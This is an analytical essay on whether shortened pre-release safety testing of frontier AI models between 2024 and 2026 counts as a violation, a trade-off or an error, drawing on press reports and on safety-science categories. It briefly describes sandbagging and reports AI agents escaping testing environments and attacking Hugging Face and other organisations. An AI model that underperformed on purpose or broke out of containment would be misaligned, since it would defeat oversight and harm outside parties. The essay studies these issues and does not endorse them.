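# Shortened safety testing of frontier AI models before release: violation, trade-off or error?

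## How frontier models are tested before release, and how safety science sorts failures

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their day, such as those that run ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Before a developer releases a new model, its staff and often outside specialists test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and dangerous tendencies, such as deceiving the people who oversee it. The testing window is the time between testers getting the model and its release. In 2024 and 2025, press reports and outside testers said that leading developers had shortened this window to meet launch dates. Whether doing so is a violation, a reasonable trade-off or an error depends partly on how the testing works and partly on distinctions that safety scientists drew long ago for power stations, railways and oil rigs.

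### From checkpoint to system card

Most large developers publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangers they test for and what they do when a model reaches a danger threshold. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the steps in order and in some detail. It binds only OpenAI, but it gives a fair idea of what a pre-release test involves.

Testing begins when testers receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training. A checkpoint from near release resembles the model the public will get, though developers may still change it. Commercial models refuse many dangerous requests, and a refusal hides whether the model could have answered. OpenAI therefore tests a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds, at the most powerful settings and inside the best available scaffolds (the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks). It does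 this to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model.

Every model that the framework covers first goes through automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, at which the model may have become dangerous. The questions on biological weapons cover five stages, from the first idea to the release of the agent, and include how to fix a failed laboratory procedure. Because nobody builds the weapon, the tests only approximate the real task, and a low score is reassuring only to the extent that the approximation is good.

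In *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), OpenAI distinguishes red teaming, in which people try to break particular safeguards, from expert probing, in which specialists bring their own problems to the model and judge the help they get. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a panel of specialists worked through biological scenarios of their own design on a version that answers any request. They then scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice. OpenAI also counts laboratory studies among the slower, deeper checks.

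Meanwhile, testers work on elicitation, which means getting the most out of a model through better prompts, better tools or further training. A model that fails a task may pass it days later with a better prompt. OpenAI therefore treats any single round of elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what the model can do in the world. Although success proves that the model has an ability, failure may be a false negative, a result that misses a real danger, and testers usually check by trying again.

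External evaluators, such as METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, add their own methods. OpenAI gave outside groups early checkpoints of GPT-5 to test for long-running autonomous work, scheming, laboratory planning and offensive hacking. Those testing hacking and biology got the model both with and without its safeguards. Several groups could read the model's written reasoning, which can expose sandbagging, where a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. External review can be slow. Before releasing its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and retrain, OpenAI asked outsiders to review its own worst-case experiments. Sharing the material and collecting recommendations took several weeks, and the review changed the final experiments. OpenAI's written commitment to outside testing is also weaker than its commitment to the other steps. It promises outside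 testing of capabilities only where it judges that a release warrants deeper study, and only "when available and feasible". Its contracts bind outside testers to confidentiality and require its written approval before they publish work on unreleased models, which limits what the public can learn about any one testing period.

The results of the automated tests go in a report to an internal review group, which at OpenAI is the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold and needs safeguards, find that it has not, or ask for deeper research before deciding. If it asks for more research, the work goes back to the experts late in the testing window. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision and may reject the group's advice, with oversight from a board committee. The developer releases the model with a system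 card, which reports the tests and their results.

Extra rounds of testing can turn a suspected danger into a firm finding, as happened with Astra, a model that OpenAI tested in the summer of 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that, after a few days of internal tests and expert assessments, it could not rule out that Astra's hacking ability was at its highest danger level, "Critical". More than three weeks later, on 1 September, after gathering more evidence and running further evaluations, OpenAI placed Astra at that level in *Path to Astra*.

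### Why delays fall on testing

The final checks need a model close to the finished product, so testing takes place between the end of training and the launch. The end of training is the harder date to control. Suppose a company plans to finish training eight weeks before launch and to spend all eight on tests, but training overruns by five weeks. If the launch date stands, three weeks remain for testing, without anyone having had to decide that three weeks are enough.

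Shorter testing periods affect some tests more than others. A company with spare computers can run many automated tests in parallel, but it is hard to speed up a specialist's examination of the model or an outside tester's repeated attempts to draw out its capabilities. OpenAI cited its faster pace of releases as a reason for adopting methods that scale, with periodic deeper studies to check that the automated tests still measure what they should. This is a sensible response to a crowded schedule, but it makes each release depend more on automated tests as proxies for deeper study.

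One remedy is to give testers an earlier checkpoint, which allows them more days but differs somewhat from the model that will ship. Another is to spread the testing out. In August 2026, after its agents had broken into the model-sharing company Hugging Face, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it now required stronger evidence throughout training of aligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that follows its developers' intentions and stays open to their oversight. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before employees begin using a research model, and another before the model goes to the public. The company adds that the new requirements slow its releases and that it holds a model back when it needs more time. This process relies less on the last few weeks before release than the older one, under which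 the disputes of 2024 and 2025 arose.

### Shorter than what?

Calling a testing window short means comparing it with something. In *Human error and models of behaviour*, a report for Norway's Institute for Energy Technology, Salvatore Massaiu (2006) argues more generally that an action is an error only in relation to a standard of correct performance. For example, an operator who opens a valve at a certain moment makes an error only if some standard requires the valve to be shut at that moment.

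Compressed testing is testing in a window shorter than some baseline, and there are at least four possible baselines: the developer's earlier practice, its own plan for this model, a written rule, or the testers' judgement of what the work needs. A ten-day window, for example, is short for a company that spent two months testing its last model, and shorter than planned if the schedule allowed three weeks. It may still satisfy a written rule that lists tests but sets no minimum number of days, while a tester who needed a month will call it inadequate. All four verdicts can be true of the same ten days, so a claim that a company "cut testing" settles very little unless the baseline is specified. Falling short of a written rule breaks that rule, but falling short only of last year's practice is a violation only if the company had promised to continue it.

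Massaiu adds that how a failure is classified also depends on who is judging it. Someone who misunderstands a procedure and follows it as he understands it believes he has complied, while an inspector sees a plain breach. Anyone classifying failures has to state whose knowledge and whose standard they are using.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Safety science commonly sorts failures using a scheme from the psychologist James Reason. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason (2008) traces his interest in violations to the Chernobyl reactor explosion of 1986. The planners had made mistakes, and an operator had made a slip that let the power fall too low. But in the last half hour, the operators also deliberately broke a series of safety procedures to finish testing a safety device while they still had the chance. Although nobody meant any harm, "error"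 did not describe what they had done, so Reason made violations a separate category.

*Reducing error and influencing behaviour*, published by the British workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), defines slips, lapses, mistakes and violations. A slip is an action that does not go as planned. In one case, a chemist transposes two figures in a calculation, a reaction gets only 70 per cent of the base it needs, and the plant explodes. A lapse is a failure of memory, as when a tanker driver answers a telephone, comes back and drives away with the hose still attached. A mistake is an action that goes as planned when the plan itself is wrong. For example, an operator who expects a tank to take half an hour to fill ignores the high-level alarms, not knowing that someone has fitted a wider pipe, and the tank overflows. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule or procedure,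 and HSE notes that most people who commit one are trying to get the job done.

Writers on safety usually divide violations further, by what lies behind them.

In a routine violation, breaking the rule has become the normal way of working. *Human factors*, by the Australian offshore regulator NOPSEMA, gives the example of an office building where everybody uses the fire stairs to move between floors even though the rules forbid it.

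A situational violation comes from the circumstances of the job, such as time pressure or too few staff. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from Ireland's Health and Safety Authority, gives a mild example, in which a worker leaves off protective gear because it is uncomfortable for the task. Reason describes a grimmer one from British Rail, which forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine pushed the wagons together. Some couplings were too short to fasten except at the moment the push squeezed the buffers, so men stood between the wagons, and some died each year. Authorities differ on whether "situational" requires that the job be impossible within the rules, as it nearly was for the shunters, or merely hard.

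Exceptional violations are rare and happen in emergencies or other abnormal conditions. One example is a driver who runs a red light with a badly bleeding passenger in the car. Another is a pipeline inspector who sees a colleague collapse from gas in a pit and jumps in after him, against all his training. This has happened repeatedly, according to Reason, with fatal results.

An optimising violation breaks a rule for some gain that the job did not require. Reason has personal pleasure in mind, as when a motorist speeds for fun, but that is too narrow for companies. *Human error and non-compliance* (2011), from the Energy Institute, a professional body, lists rule-breaking for the employer's real or supposed benefit alongside rule-breaking for one's own. Both count as optimising violations, and so would skipping a required test purely to beat a rival to market. HSE has no optimising class,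 which is some reason not to treat the four types as definitive.

### Three questions

These cases differ in whether there was a rule, whether the person knew they were breaking it, and why they made the choice.

If no rule covered the task, there was no violation, even if the outcome was bad. Reason calls such cases improvisation, which may be sound or mistaken. There was not necessarily an error either. Someone who knows a shortcut's drawbacks and accepts them has made a trade-off, while someone who wrongly thinks it has none has made a mistake. If there was a rule but the person did not know that the plan went against it, the Energy Institute classifies the case under mistakes and unintentional non-compliance. The third question applies only when the person knowingly broke a rule. The answer (habit, pressure, emergency or gain) determines the type of violation.

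In its online guidance, HSE warns that some failures fit no single category and that people often take a mistake caused by poor training for a violation. NOPSEMA observes that a situational violation may become routine if nobody removes the pressure behind it. A person can also break a rule knowingly while misjudging the danger, which makes the act both a violation and a mistake. Reason coined the word "misvention" for this and applied it to the Chernobyl operators.

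A harder problem is that the scheme was developed for individuals at work, such as shunters and control-room operators, whereas an organisation sets the testing window. An evaluator who has only five days to run tests may have broken no rule and may know exactly what is missing. The executive who set the launch date months earlier may know neither the rules nor what is missing. HSE uses the term "latent failures" for failures by managers and designers far from the work itself, which can stay hidden until something triggers them. The three questions can therefore have different answers for different people in the same company.

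Shortened testing is a situational violation if a rule required more testing, the people responsible knew this, and the deadline or a shortage of staff led them to break the rule. It is a trade-off if no rule required more and the company knowingly accepted less assurance to release the model sooner. It is an error if the company wrongly believed the shorter tests were adequate.

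## What was reported about shortened testing, 2024 to 2026

Applying these definitions to a real launch requires facts that developers seldom publish, such as when testers received the model, who set the release date and whether anyone asked for more time. Most of what is known comes from current and former employees who spoke to reporters anonymously. Less comes from outside testers and former staff who spoke on the record. Nearly all the press reports concern OpenAI. It may have hurried more than its rivals, or more of its staff may have talked to reporters, and the reports don't show which.

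### GPT-4o and o1, 2024

OpenAI released GPT-4o on 13 May 2024. In July the Washington Post reported the accounts of three people familiar with the matter, who asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. They said OpenAI's leaders had set a May launch date and members of the safety team felt pressed to rush the tests to meet it.

In October 2023, OpenAI announced a preparedness team to look for abilities that could lead to many deaths or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. GPT-4o was the team's first big chance to apply its new testing protocol. If the risks looked high enough, the protocol called for human evaluators, including biologists with doctorates, and for outside auditors. The team ran the evaluations in one week, despite complaints from some employees.

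Before the testing began, OpenAI invited employees to a party at one of its San Francisco offices to celebrate the product. One of the three sources complained to the Post that the company had planned the party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch" and had "basically failed at the process". The invitation suggests that whoever sent it expected the tests to end in a launch, though it is weak evidence because a company can cancel a party. Many of the unhappy employees also thought that GPT-4o would pass, but they were dismayed that the company treated its new protocol as an afterthought.

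The most detailed description of the week came from a representative of the preparedness team, whom the Post also quoted anonymously. In April, seeing that time would be tight, he went to the company's leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. They agreed on a "fallback plan" to launch an earlier version of GPT-4o, which the team had already tested, if the evaluations turned up anything alarming. A few weeks before the launch date, the team began dry runs to be ready "the moment we have the model". It booked human evaluators in different cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviews the results, to expect limited time to analyse them.

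These preparations make the week of testing look more adequate than its length alone suggests. A team that has rehearsed its tests and has its evaluators waiting can do more in seven days than one that starts from nothing. The fallback plan also made a bad result less disruptive, because OpenAI could have withdrawn the newest version and still kept its launch date. But the plan could help only with dangers that the week's tests could reveal. Rehearsal also could do little for the Safety Advisory Group, which had to judge results that were available only after the tests had finished.

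The representative told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests and that the team had not skimped on them. He also called the timing "squeezed" and said the company was rethinking its whole approach. "After that, we said, 'Let's not do it again,'" he recalled. Lindsey Held, an OpenAI spokesperson, said the company had not cut corners, though the launch had been stressful for its teams. She cited extensive internal and external tests and said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features while safety work on them continued. She said the company had committed to allocating more time in future.

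The company and its critics agreed that the evaluations had taken a week but disagreed about whether that was enough. Neither side compared the week with earlier practice, and the protocol was so new that there was little to compare it with. The baseline was instead the judgement of the people who did the evaluations, and they disagreed with each other.

In September 2024 the Wall Street Journal covered the launch in a report on OpenAI's internal conflicts. According to Beebom, a technology site that summarised the report, researchers had nine days for the safety evaluations, worked 20 hours a day and had no time to double-check their results. A few days later, Kahn, Goldman and Hays (2024), in *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI*, reported in Fortune that several sources had independently confirmed parts of this timeline. One person familiar with the rollout described the same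 nine days, with working days of more than 20 hours. Nobody can work such hours for nine days in a row, so the figure probably describes the longest days. The small difference between nine days and a single week might arise because one count includes preparation or analysis and the other includes only the tests.

Kahn and colleagues also reported that Murati had sometimes delayed a launch, over the objections of commercial teams, when safety staff said they needed more time. They pleaded with her again over GPT-4o, but this time she said the date could not move. The sources attributed this to competition with Google. OpenAI knew that Google planned to announce new AI features on 14 May at Google I/O, its annual developer conference, and scheduled its own event for the day before. The dates fit that explanation but don't prove it. If it is right, OpenAI based the deadline on Google's schedule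 rather than on how long the tests would take. Beebom also relays the Journal's report that Murati had held back SearchGPT and a voice mode for ChatGPT because they were not ready, so launch dates at OpenAI could move when an executive wanted them to.

The second account conflicts with the first on whether testing was finished before launch. The preparedness representative had said that the week was enough to complete the tests. The source in Fortune said that the testing was "not entirely concluded or verified" at launch and that the safety team had reached only a preliminary view that the model was safe. Both could be true if the team had run every test on its list but had not finished checking the results, which is roughly what the Journal described. One source said that a researcher later found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's own threshold for persuasiveness, but the company attributes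 that finding to flawed tests.

OpenAI denied the account in Fortune. It said that its internal safety and readiness processes alone determine when it releases a model, and that it had followed a "deliberate and empirical" process for GPT-4o. This is hard to reconcile with its statements in July, when its own representative called the timing squeezed and its spokesperson spoke of allowing more time in future. The evidence on this episode is fairly strong. Two newsrooms heard similar things from unnamed insiders, a third confirmed parts of the story through its own sources, and the company conceded how long the tests lasted. The evidence for the motive and the refusal to move the date is weaker because it comes from a handful of anonymous sources.

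Two former employees had already complained about haste under their own names. Jan Leike, who had led a team working on how to control far more capable AI, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer, said he had noticed a pattern of rushed and "not very solid" safety work done to meet shipping dates. Saunders had left in February, before the GPT-4o tests, so the pattern he described predated them. Neither said how long any test had lasted.

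The evidence of shortened testing is weaker for o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI introduced on 12 September 2024. One source told Kahn and colleagues that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pushed for its release almost as soon as training ended, largely to impress investors in a funding round worth up to $7 billion. Some staff thought the model too inconsistent and not safe enough, and many teams under Murati thought it was not ready, but they were overruled. The source added that the team that refines a trained model to make it more helpful and safer was still working on o1 after its release, a step that normally comes before release. OpenAI responded with a statement from Zico Kolter and Paul Nakasone, two members of its board's safety committee, who said that the release had shown rigorous evaluations and safeguards. Neither side said how many days the testers had, so the account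 is evidence that staff objections were overruled but not that testing was short.

### The Financial Times report, April 2025

On 11 April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time and resources it spent on safety testing. The article, by Cristina Criddle, is reproduced in *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) and draws on eight people familiar with the company's testing. They said that staff and outside groups had recently been given "just days" to evaluate OpenAI's latest models, compared with several months in the past. They also said the tests had become less thorough because the company was under pressure to release quickly and stay ahead of Google, Meta and xAI.

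This complaint had a different baseline from the one about GPT-4o. The sources compared OpenAI's testing of o3 with its earlier testing of GPT-4, which it released in March 2023 after testers had had six months with it. Some testers of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI hoped to release as early as the following week, had less than a week. One of them called the hurry reckless and said OpenAI had tested more thoroughly when the technology mattered less. A person who had tested GPT-4 said some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing.

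However, comparing six months of testing for GPT-4 with a few days for o3 makes the loss of effort per person look larger than it was. The Financial Times (2023) interviewed more than a dozen of the outside experts who had tested GPT-4 before its release and found that each had spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model, spread over several months. An expert who tested o3 full time for five days could also have spent 40 hours on it.

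It does not exaggerate the loss of elapsed time, which is useful in ways that harder work can't replace. The experts reported their findings on GPT-4 to OpenAI, which retrained the model in response before launching it more widely. Finding a problem, changing the model and testing it again takes weeks, however hard people work. An expert who has months to test can also return to a puzzling answer after thinking about it, or after someone else has found a better way to ask the question.

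OpenAI said that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly through automated tests, and that this had shortened them. Johannes Heidecke, then its head of safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. It rejected two other complaints in the article, about tests on specially trained versions of the models and about the use of early checkpoints.

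The report is the strongest single piece of press evidence that practice changed. It had eight sources, which is many for a story about a company's internal procedures, and they included people who had done the testing. The company also accepted, in its explanation, that the time had fallen. The evidence that the tests had become worse is weaker. It rests on the sources' judgement against Heidecke's, and neither side published anything that would let an outsider compare the o3 tests with those for GPT-4.

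Later coverage added no independent support. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) and The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* both relay the Financial Times. The Decoder also broadens the claim, writing that testers "now have just days" to evaluate o3, when the original said that *some* testers had less than a week. The three people who spoke to the Post in 2024 may also overlap with the eight who spoke to the Financial Times a year later, but the sources are anonymous, so nobody outside the newsrooms can tell.

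### How long outside testers have had

Shortly afterwards, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates whether AI systems could escape human control, complained about how little time it had to test o3. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test the company's newest AI models* quotes METR as saying it evaluated the model "in a relatively short time" and only with simple scaffolds. METR expected that more effort to elicit the model's abilities would produce higher scores.

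Unlike most of the sources so far, METR spoke under its own name about its own work. It also depends on developers for early access to their models, so it has more reason to soften a complaint than to exaggerate one. The phrase "relatively short" doesn't specify a length, and it reflects METR's own judgment of how much time the work needed. METR added that testing before release is not sufficient by itself to manage risk, so a longer window would have addressed only part of its concern.

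Dates or rough lengths of testing are available for a few other models. METR had GPT-4.5 for one week before OpenAI released it in February 2025. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and scheming, and the UK AI Security Institute each had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026). Apollo received Claude Opus 4.6 on Saturday 24 January 2026, and Anthropic released it twelve days later, on 5 February. That left eight full working days before the launch.

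| Model and release | Testers | Time before release | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Testers, including outside experts | Six months, with 10 to 40 hours of work for each expert interviewed | Sources of the Financial Times in 2025 for the months; Financial Times interviews in 2023 for the hours |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | METR |
| o3, April 2025 | METR | "A relatively short time" | METR, quoted by TechCrunch |
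| o3, April 2025 | Some testers, perhaps including staff | Less than a week | Sources of the Financial Times, before the release |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Apollo Research; UK AI Security Institute | Less than a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Apollo Research | Twelve days | Anthropic |

The table shows that outsiders had about as little time with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as with OpenAI's models of the same year, so short windows were not limited to one company, although the press reports alone might suggest that they were. No one has reported that Anthropic's safety staff begged for more time and were refused, as OpenAI's reportedly were with GPT-4o. A short external window can result from a rushed launch or from a developer's decision to bring outsiders in late.

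The table is too small to show a trend. Only GPT-4 had a window of months, and every later dated window lasted between a few days and just under two weeks. The table also includes only cases that someone chose to describe, and testers may be more likely to mention a window that was too short than one that was long enough. Charnock and colleagues surveyed published evaluation reports by developers and testers and found a much wider range. Some outside testers had no access before release, some had less than a week, and some had more than 20 working days (at least four weeks).

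The survey cites METR and OpenAI documents from 2025 as evidence of longer evaluations and better access to models' written reasoning. But it concludes that outside evaluators still get "days rather than weeks", and that what they get is inconsistent. Both findings are consistent with developers deciding case by case how early to give outside evaluators access.

What testers can do in a given number of days depends largely on their access to the model. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels. With black-box access, testers can only put questions to the model and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. With white-box access, testers can examine all of the internal workings and train the model further. An evaluator with five days of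 white-box access might learn more than one with a month of black-box access. Evaluators who get no early access have to test the commercial product, when the public already has the model. The product's guardrails can hide what the model is able to do, and its usage limits can leave evaluators with too few answers for reliable statistics.

The time outside testers had with a model also does not show how long its developer tested it. OpenAI's staff had tested an earlier version of GPT-4o before the week in May, and a developer's employees can work on successive checkpoints while outsiders wait for one that is nearly finished. A company could therefore test a model for two months and still give METR a week. The length of internal testing does not show how long outsiders had either, and the nine days for GPT-4o cover only the work of OpenAI's own teams. The April 2025 report said that both staff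 and outside groups had "just days", but gave no separate figures.

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was delaying the launch of Astra because attackers might use the model to overwhelm human defenders. OpenAI later placed Astra at its highest danger level for hacking. The delay is a clear counter-example to the claim that the company always puts the launch date first, although OpenAI announced it under unusual scrutiny, weeks after its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Anthropic also reduced its testing that summer, not to meet a launch date but because the tests themselves had become a source of danger. After disclosing on 30 July that its own models had caused breaches, it said that it had stopped testing its technology on cybersecurity problems.

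### Warnings from inside OpenAI, 2026

The New York Times reported on 29 September 2026 that two OpenAI employees had emailed top executives because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during capability tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. According to the employees, the company added no further security measures. Months later, its models broke out of their testing environments and attacked Hugging Face and other organisations. The Straits Times in Singapore ran the report as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), and the Indian newspaper DT Next also carried it.

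The story concerns the safeguards around a test and doesn't include the length of any test, so it can't be counted as a report of shortened testing. It is relevant because the executives refused a safety request in order to keep a release date, as reportedly also happened in 2024 when the safety teams asked Murati for more time. This time the staff were asking for better protection during the tests, which might or might not have slowed the testing.

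The reporters had seen messages in which employees raised their concerns, so it is hard to dispute that the warnings were given. The claim that nothing changed afterwards comes from the employees. Two of them also told the New York Times that colleagues had raised such concerns for months and that the company had brushed them aside or acted too slowly. The article does not establish that better monitoring would have prevented the attack. Drew Pusateri, an OpenAI spokesperson, said that the company took safety concerns seriously and had slowed some of its AI development, but acknowledged "a need to move faster" on security. The newspaper disclosed that it is suing OpenAI over copyright. Google, Meta and Anthropic had also reported escapes from testing environments, so weak containment was not unique to OpenAI.

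A few days later a former employee criticised the pace of OpenAI's launches under his own name. David Robinson worked at the company for three and a half years, helped to draft its preparedness framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models, so he was well placed to know how much testing lay behind each report. In an essay in The Atlantic, which Reuters summarised in The Business Times' *'Time for trial and error is over'*, he wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and fails to take the care that he believes the work needs. In the passages quoted by Reuters and Mint's *'No place to grow artificial minds'*, he gives no durations and does not say which launches were rushed. These passages support the view that the haste was general and persistent, but they do not show that any particular testing period was too short.

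OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. It could point to Astra and to GPT-6.1 Astra, a newer model that it decided in September not to release because its researchers had raised security concerns. Both decisions came after the Hugging Face attack, but Robinson's experience went back to well before the attack, so his criticism and the company's reply may both be accurate about different periods.

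The latest dispute is over whether outside testers will keep their access. On 12 September Altman promised to give third-party evaluators more access, following a similar commitment by Anthropic. Early in October OpenAI dismissed three employees who worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, the three allege that the company punished them for speaking openly about safety or for working with outside researchers. Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him on his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he talked too much to third-party safety organisations. He also said he feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to end its relationship with METR. The company says the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, which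 they dispute, and that it remains committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

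## The case that shortened testing is a situational violation

The OpenAI employees who complained about the GPT-4o tests wanted more testing, but their colleagues ran the shortened tests anyway. An explanation of that week has to show why people whose job was to look for catastrophic dangers took part in a process that some of them thought inadequate. Safety researchers developed the idea of a situational violation to explain similar conduct by railway and oil workers, who knew the rules, mostly accepted them, and broke them to get the work done. On this reading, the testers departed from their procedure because the launch date left them little choice.

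Shortened testing is a situational violation only if it broke a rule. For GPT-4o, the obvious candidate is OpenAI's new testing protocol, and the argument assumes that the protocol, fairly read, required more than the team could do in a week.

### Hard to follow or impossible to follow

Safety bodies agree that situational violations come from circumstances, but they disagree about how compelling the circumstances must be. HSE's loose definition covers cases where people break a rule because they are short of time, staff or equipment, or because of extreme weather. The rule need only be very difficult to follow, or seem unsafe to staff in the conditions. The Irish regulator, HSA, requires only that someone broke a rule "due to job pressures". In HSE's own example, the circumstances are much more compelling than its definition requires. A steel erector fell 20 metres to his death from an unfinished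 structure. His employer had provided harnesses, but there was nowhere to attach them.

The Energy Institute calls a violation situational only if nobody could get the job done by strictly following the rules. Western Australia's Department of Mines and Petroleum uses nearly the same words. If a hurried worker could have complied, the violation belongs in one of the Energy Institute's classes for rule-breaking that benefits the employer or the worker.

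Shortened testing under almost any tight deadline meets the loose definition, so long as someone knowingly broke a rule to save time. Under the strict definition, whether the violation is situational depends on whether the deadline is part of the job. Suppose a team has one week, until 13 May, to run tests that need a month. If the job is just to test the model, the team can follow the rules by taking a month, but if the job is to test it by 13 May, the team can't follow them.

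The standard example of the category has the same ambiguity. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, Reason writes that standing between the moving wagons was "the only immediate way" for British Rail's shunters to join wagons with short couplings. The word "immediate" implies that there were slower ways. The railway could presumably have sent for a longer coupling or left those wagons out of the train. A shunter had no authority to do either, so the time limit was a fixed condition of his job. If he counts as a situational violator in the strict sense, there is a good case that a tester who cannot move a launch date does too.

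### Evidence from railways and oil platforms

The category rests partly on a 1998 study by the psychologist Rebecca Lawton. She surveyed 36 shunters about which rules they broke and why, and used their answers to distinguish situational, exceptional and routine violations. The shunters' violations mostly came from a well-meant wish to get the job done. The sample was small and drawn from one trade, and people who break rules have an obvious reason to describe their own motives favourably. The study is therefore better evidence that well-meant violations exist than of how common they are.

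Reason also describes how such situations arise. After each accident, the people who write procedures forbid the actions that contributed to it, so the range of permitted actions shrinks as an industry ages. The range of actions needed to finish the work on time and within budget may not shrink with it, and eventually workers cannot finish the work that way without breaking rules. This history does not fit GPT-4o, since the protocol was too new to have accumulated prohibitions. But the result could be the same if one part of a company writes a demanding procedure while another sets a schedule too short to follow it.

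A larger study looked at what distinguishes people who break rules from people who don't. Hudson, Verschuur and colleagues, in *Bending The Rules*, describe a test of their theory on 182 operators and supervisors working offshore in the North Sea. Four factors did most of the predicting:

- workers expected that they would have to bend the rules to get the job done;
- they felt skilled and experienced enough to manage without following procedures slavishly;
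- they saw opportunities for shortcuts or better ways of working;
- poor planning left them solving problems as they arose.

Together these four factors statistically accounted for 64 per cent of the variation in how much workers broke rules (another passage of the same paper gives 62). A rival model, in which people are lazy and break rules unless supervisors catch and punish them, explained only 20 per cent. Adding it to the first model raised the total to 67 per cent. Good intentions predicted little, because nearly everyone had them. The researchers conclude that the way to predict whether workers will break rules is to ask them what they expect they will have to do rather than what they intend to do.

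These results favour explanations based on how work is organised, but they are weaker than they look. The study was correlational, and people who have often had to bend the rules will expect to bend them again, so the expectation may be a result of rule-breaking as well as a cause. The paper mentions no independent record of who broke which rules. The work was also done for Shell, at sites where the researchers say the company had already dealt with problems of supervision and punishment. Punishment may matter more where nobody has ever enforced the rules. In *Bending the rules II*, a 1998 manual based on the same research, Hudson, Lawton and colleagues claim that the theory predicts "more than 2/3rds of violating behaviour". That overstates the result, because explaining 64 per cent of the variance is different from predicting two thirds of violations.

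An earlier offshore survey by some of the same researchers bears more directly on the testers, because it asked how people felt about breaking rules. About 44 per cent of the workers who responded had broken rules recently. Those who were unhappy about it, whom the researchers called "sheep in wolves' clothing", made up 14.1 per cent of all respondents, and those who had no great problem with it made up 29.6 per cent. Only about a third of the North Sea rule-breakers were therefore reluctant, but where reluctance does appear, it is some evidence that a person was not acting for gain.

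### How well the GPT-4o testers fit

The testers resemble the shunters and oil workers in several ways. First, they probably believed in the rule. I infer this from their complaints, since no reporter seems to have asked them directly whether they endorsed the protocol. Many were dismayed that the company treated the protocol as an afterthought, and people who thought it pointless would be unlikely to react that way.

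The testers also had no control over the release date, which OpenAI's leaders had set, according to the Washington Post report carried by the Sun Journal. Some employees complained, and the safety team reportedly asked for more time, so the people closest to the work did not simply drift into a shorter process. The date did not change, and they did the tests in the time they had.

A safety tester who refused to run a test in too little time would not obviously have made anyone safer, because the company might have released the model anyway, knowing less about it. A shunter's refusal to step between moving wagons, by contrast, does prevent an injury. A tester who thought a rushed evaluation was better than none therefore had a reasonable argument for carrying on, but only because someone else had set the release date.

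Of the four North Sea factors, expectation fits the episode well. The preparedness team knew weeks ahead that time would be tight, and invitations to the launch party went out before the tests. HSE warns that managers who send the wrong messages about safety may encourage workers to break rules, and the invitations made it very clear that the company expected to launch. Planning fits only at the company level, because the team planned carefully but the company's schedule left it about a week with the model. The other two factors, confidence in one's own skill and an eye for shortcuts, do not describe people who were asking for more time.

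The shunter, however, breaks his rule to finish the job, while the testers seem to have worked extraordinary hours to keep theirs. If they completed every test the protocol required, as their representative maintained, they did not violate it. The best candidate for a breach, rather than the one-week length of the testing, is the decision to treat the results as good enough for a launch when, according to one source, the team had not finished verifying them. It is not publicly known whether the testers, their managers or the company's leaders made that decision. If the leaders made it, the testers, who most resemble the shunters, did not break the rule.

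The week was also only part of the testing. OpenAI reports that more than 100 outside red teamers had access to successive versions of GPT-4o from early March to late June 2024, including about ten weeks before the launch on 13 May. This doesn't resolve the complaint about the protocol, because the red teamers worked partly on early versions and were not measuring whether the model had crossed a danger threshold. But it means that the time pressure fell mainly on one set of tests, and that OpenAI could arrange longer testing when it started early enough.

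### The company wrote the rule and chose the date

The obvious objection is that nothing outside OpenAI forced it to shorten the tests. The company wrote the protocol, chose the launch date, and could have changed either. Nobody outside had the power to hold it to the protocol. According to the Washington Examiner's *OpenAI crunched safety testing in one week*, it was up to the AI companies alone to ensure they met the standards they had agreed to. On this view, OpenAI created the situation by setting a deadline that conflicted with its own rule, so the deadline does not excuse the violation.

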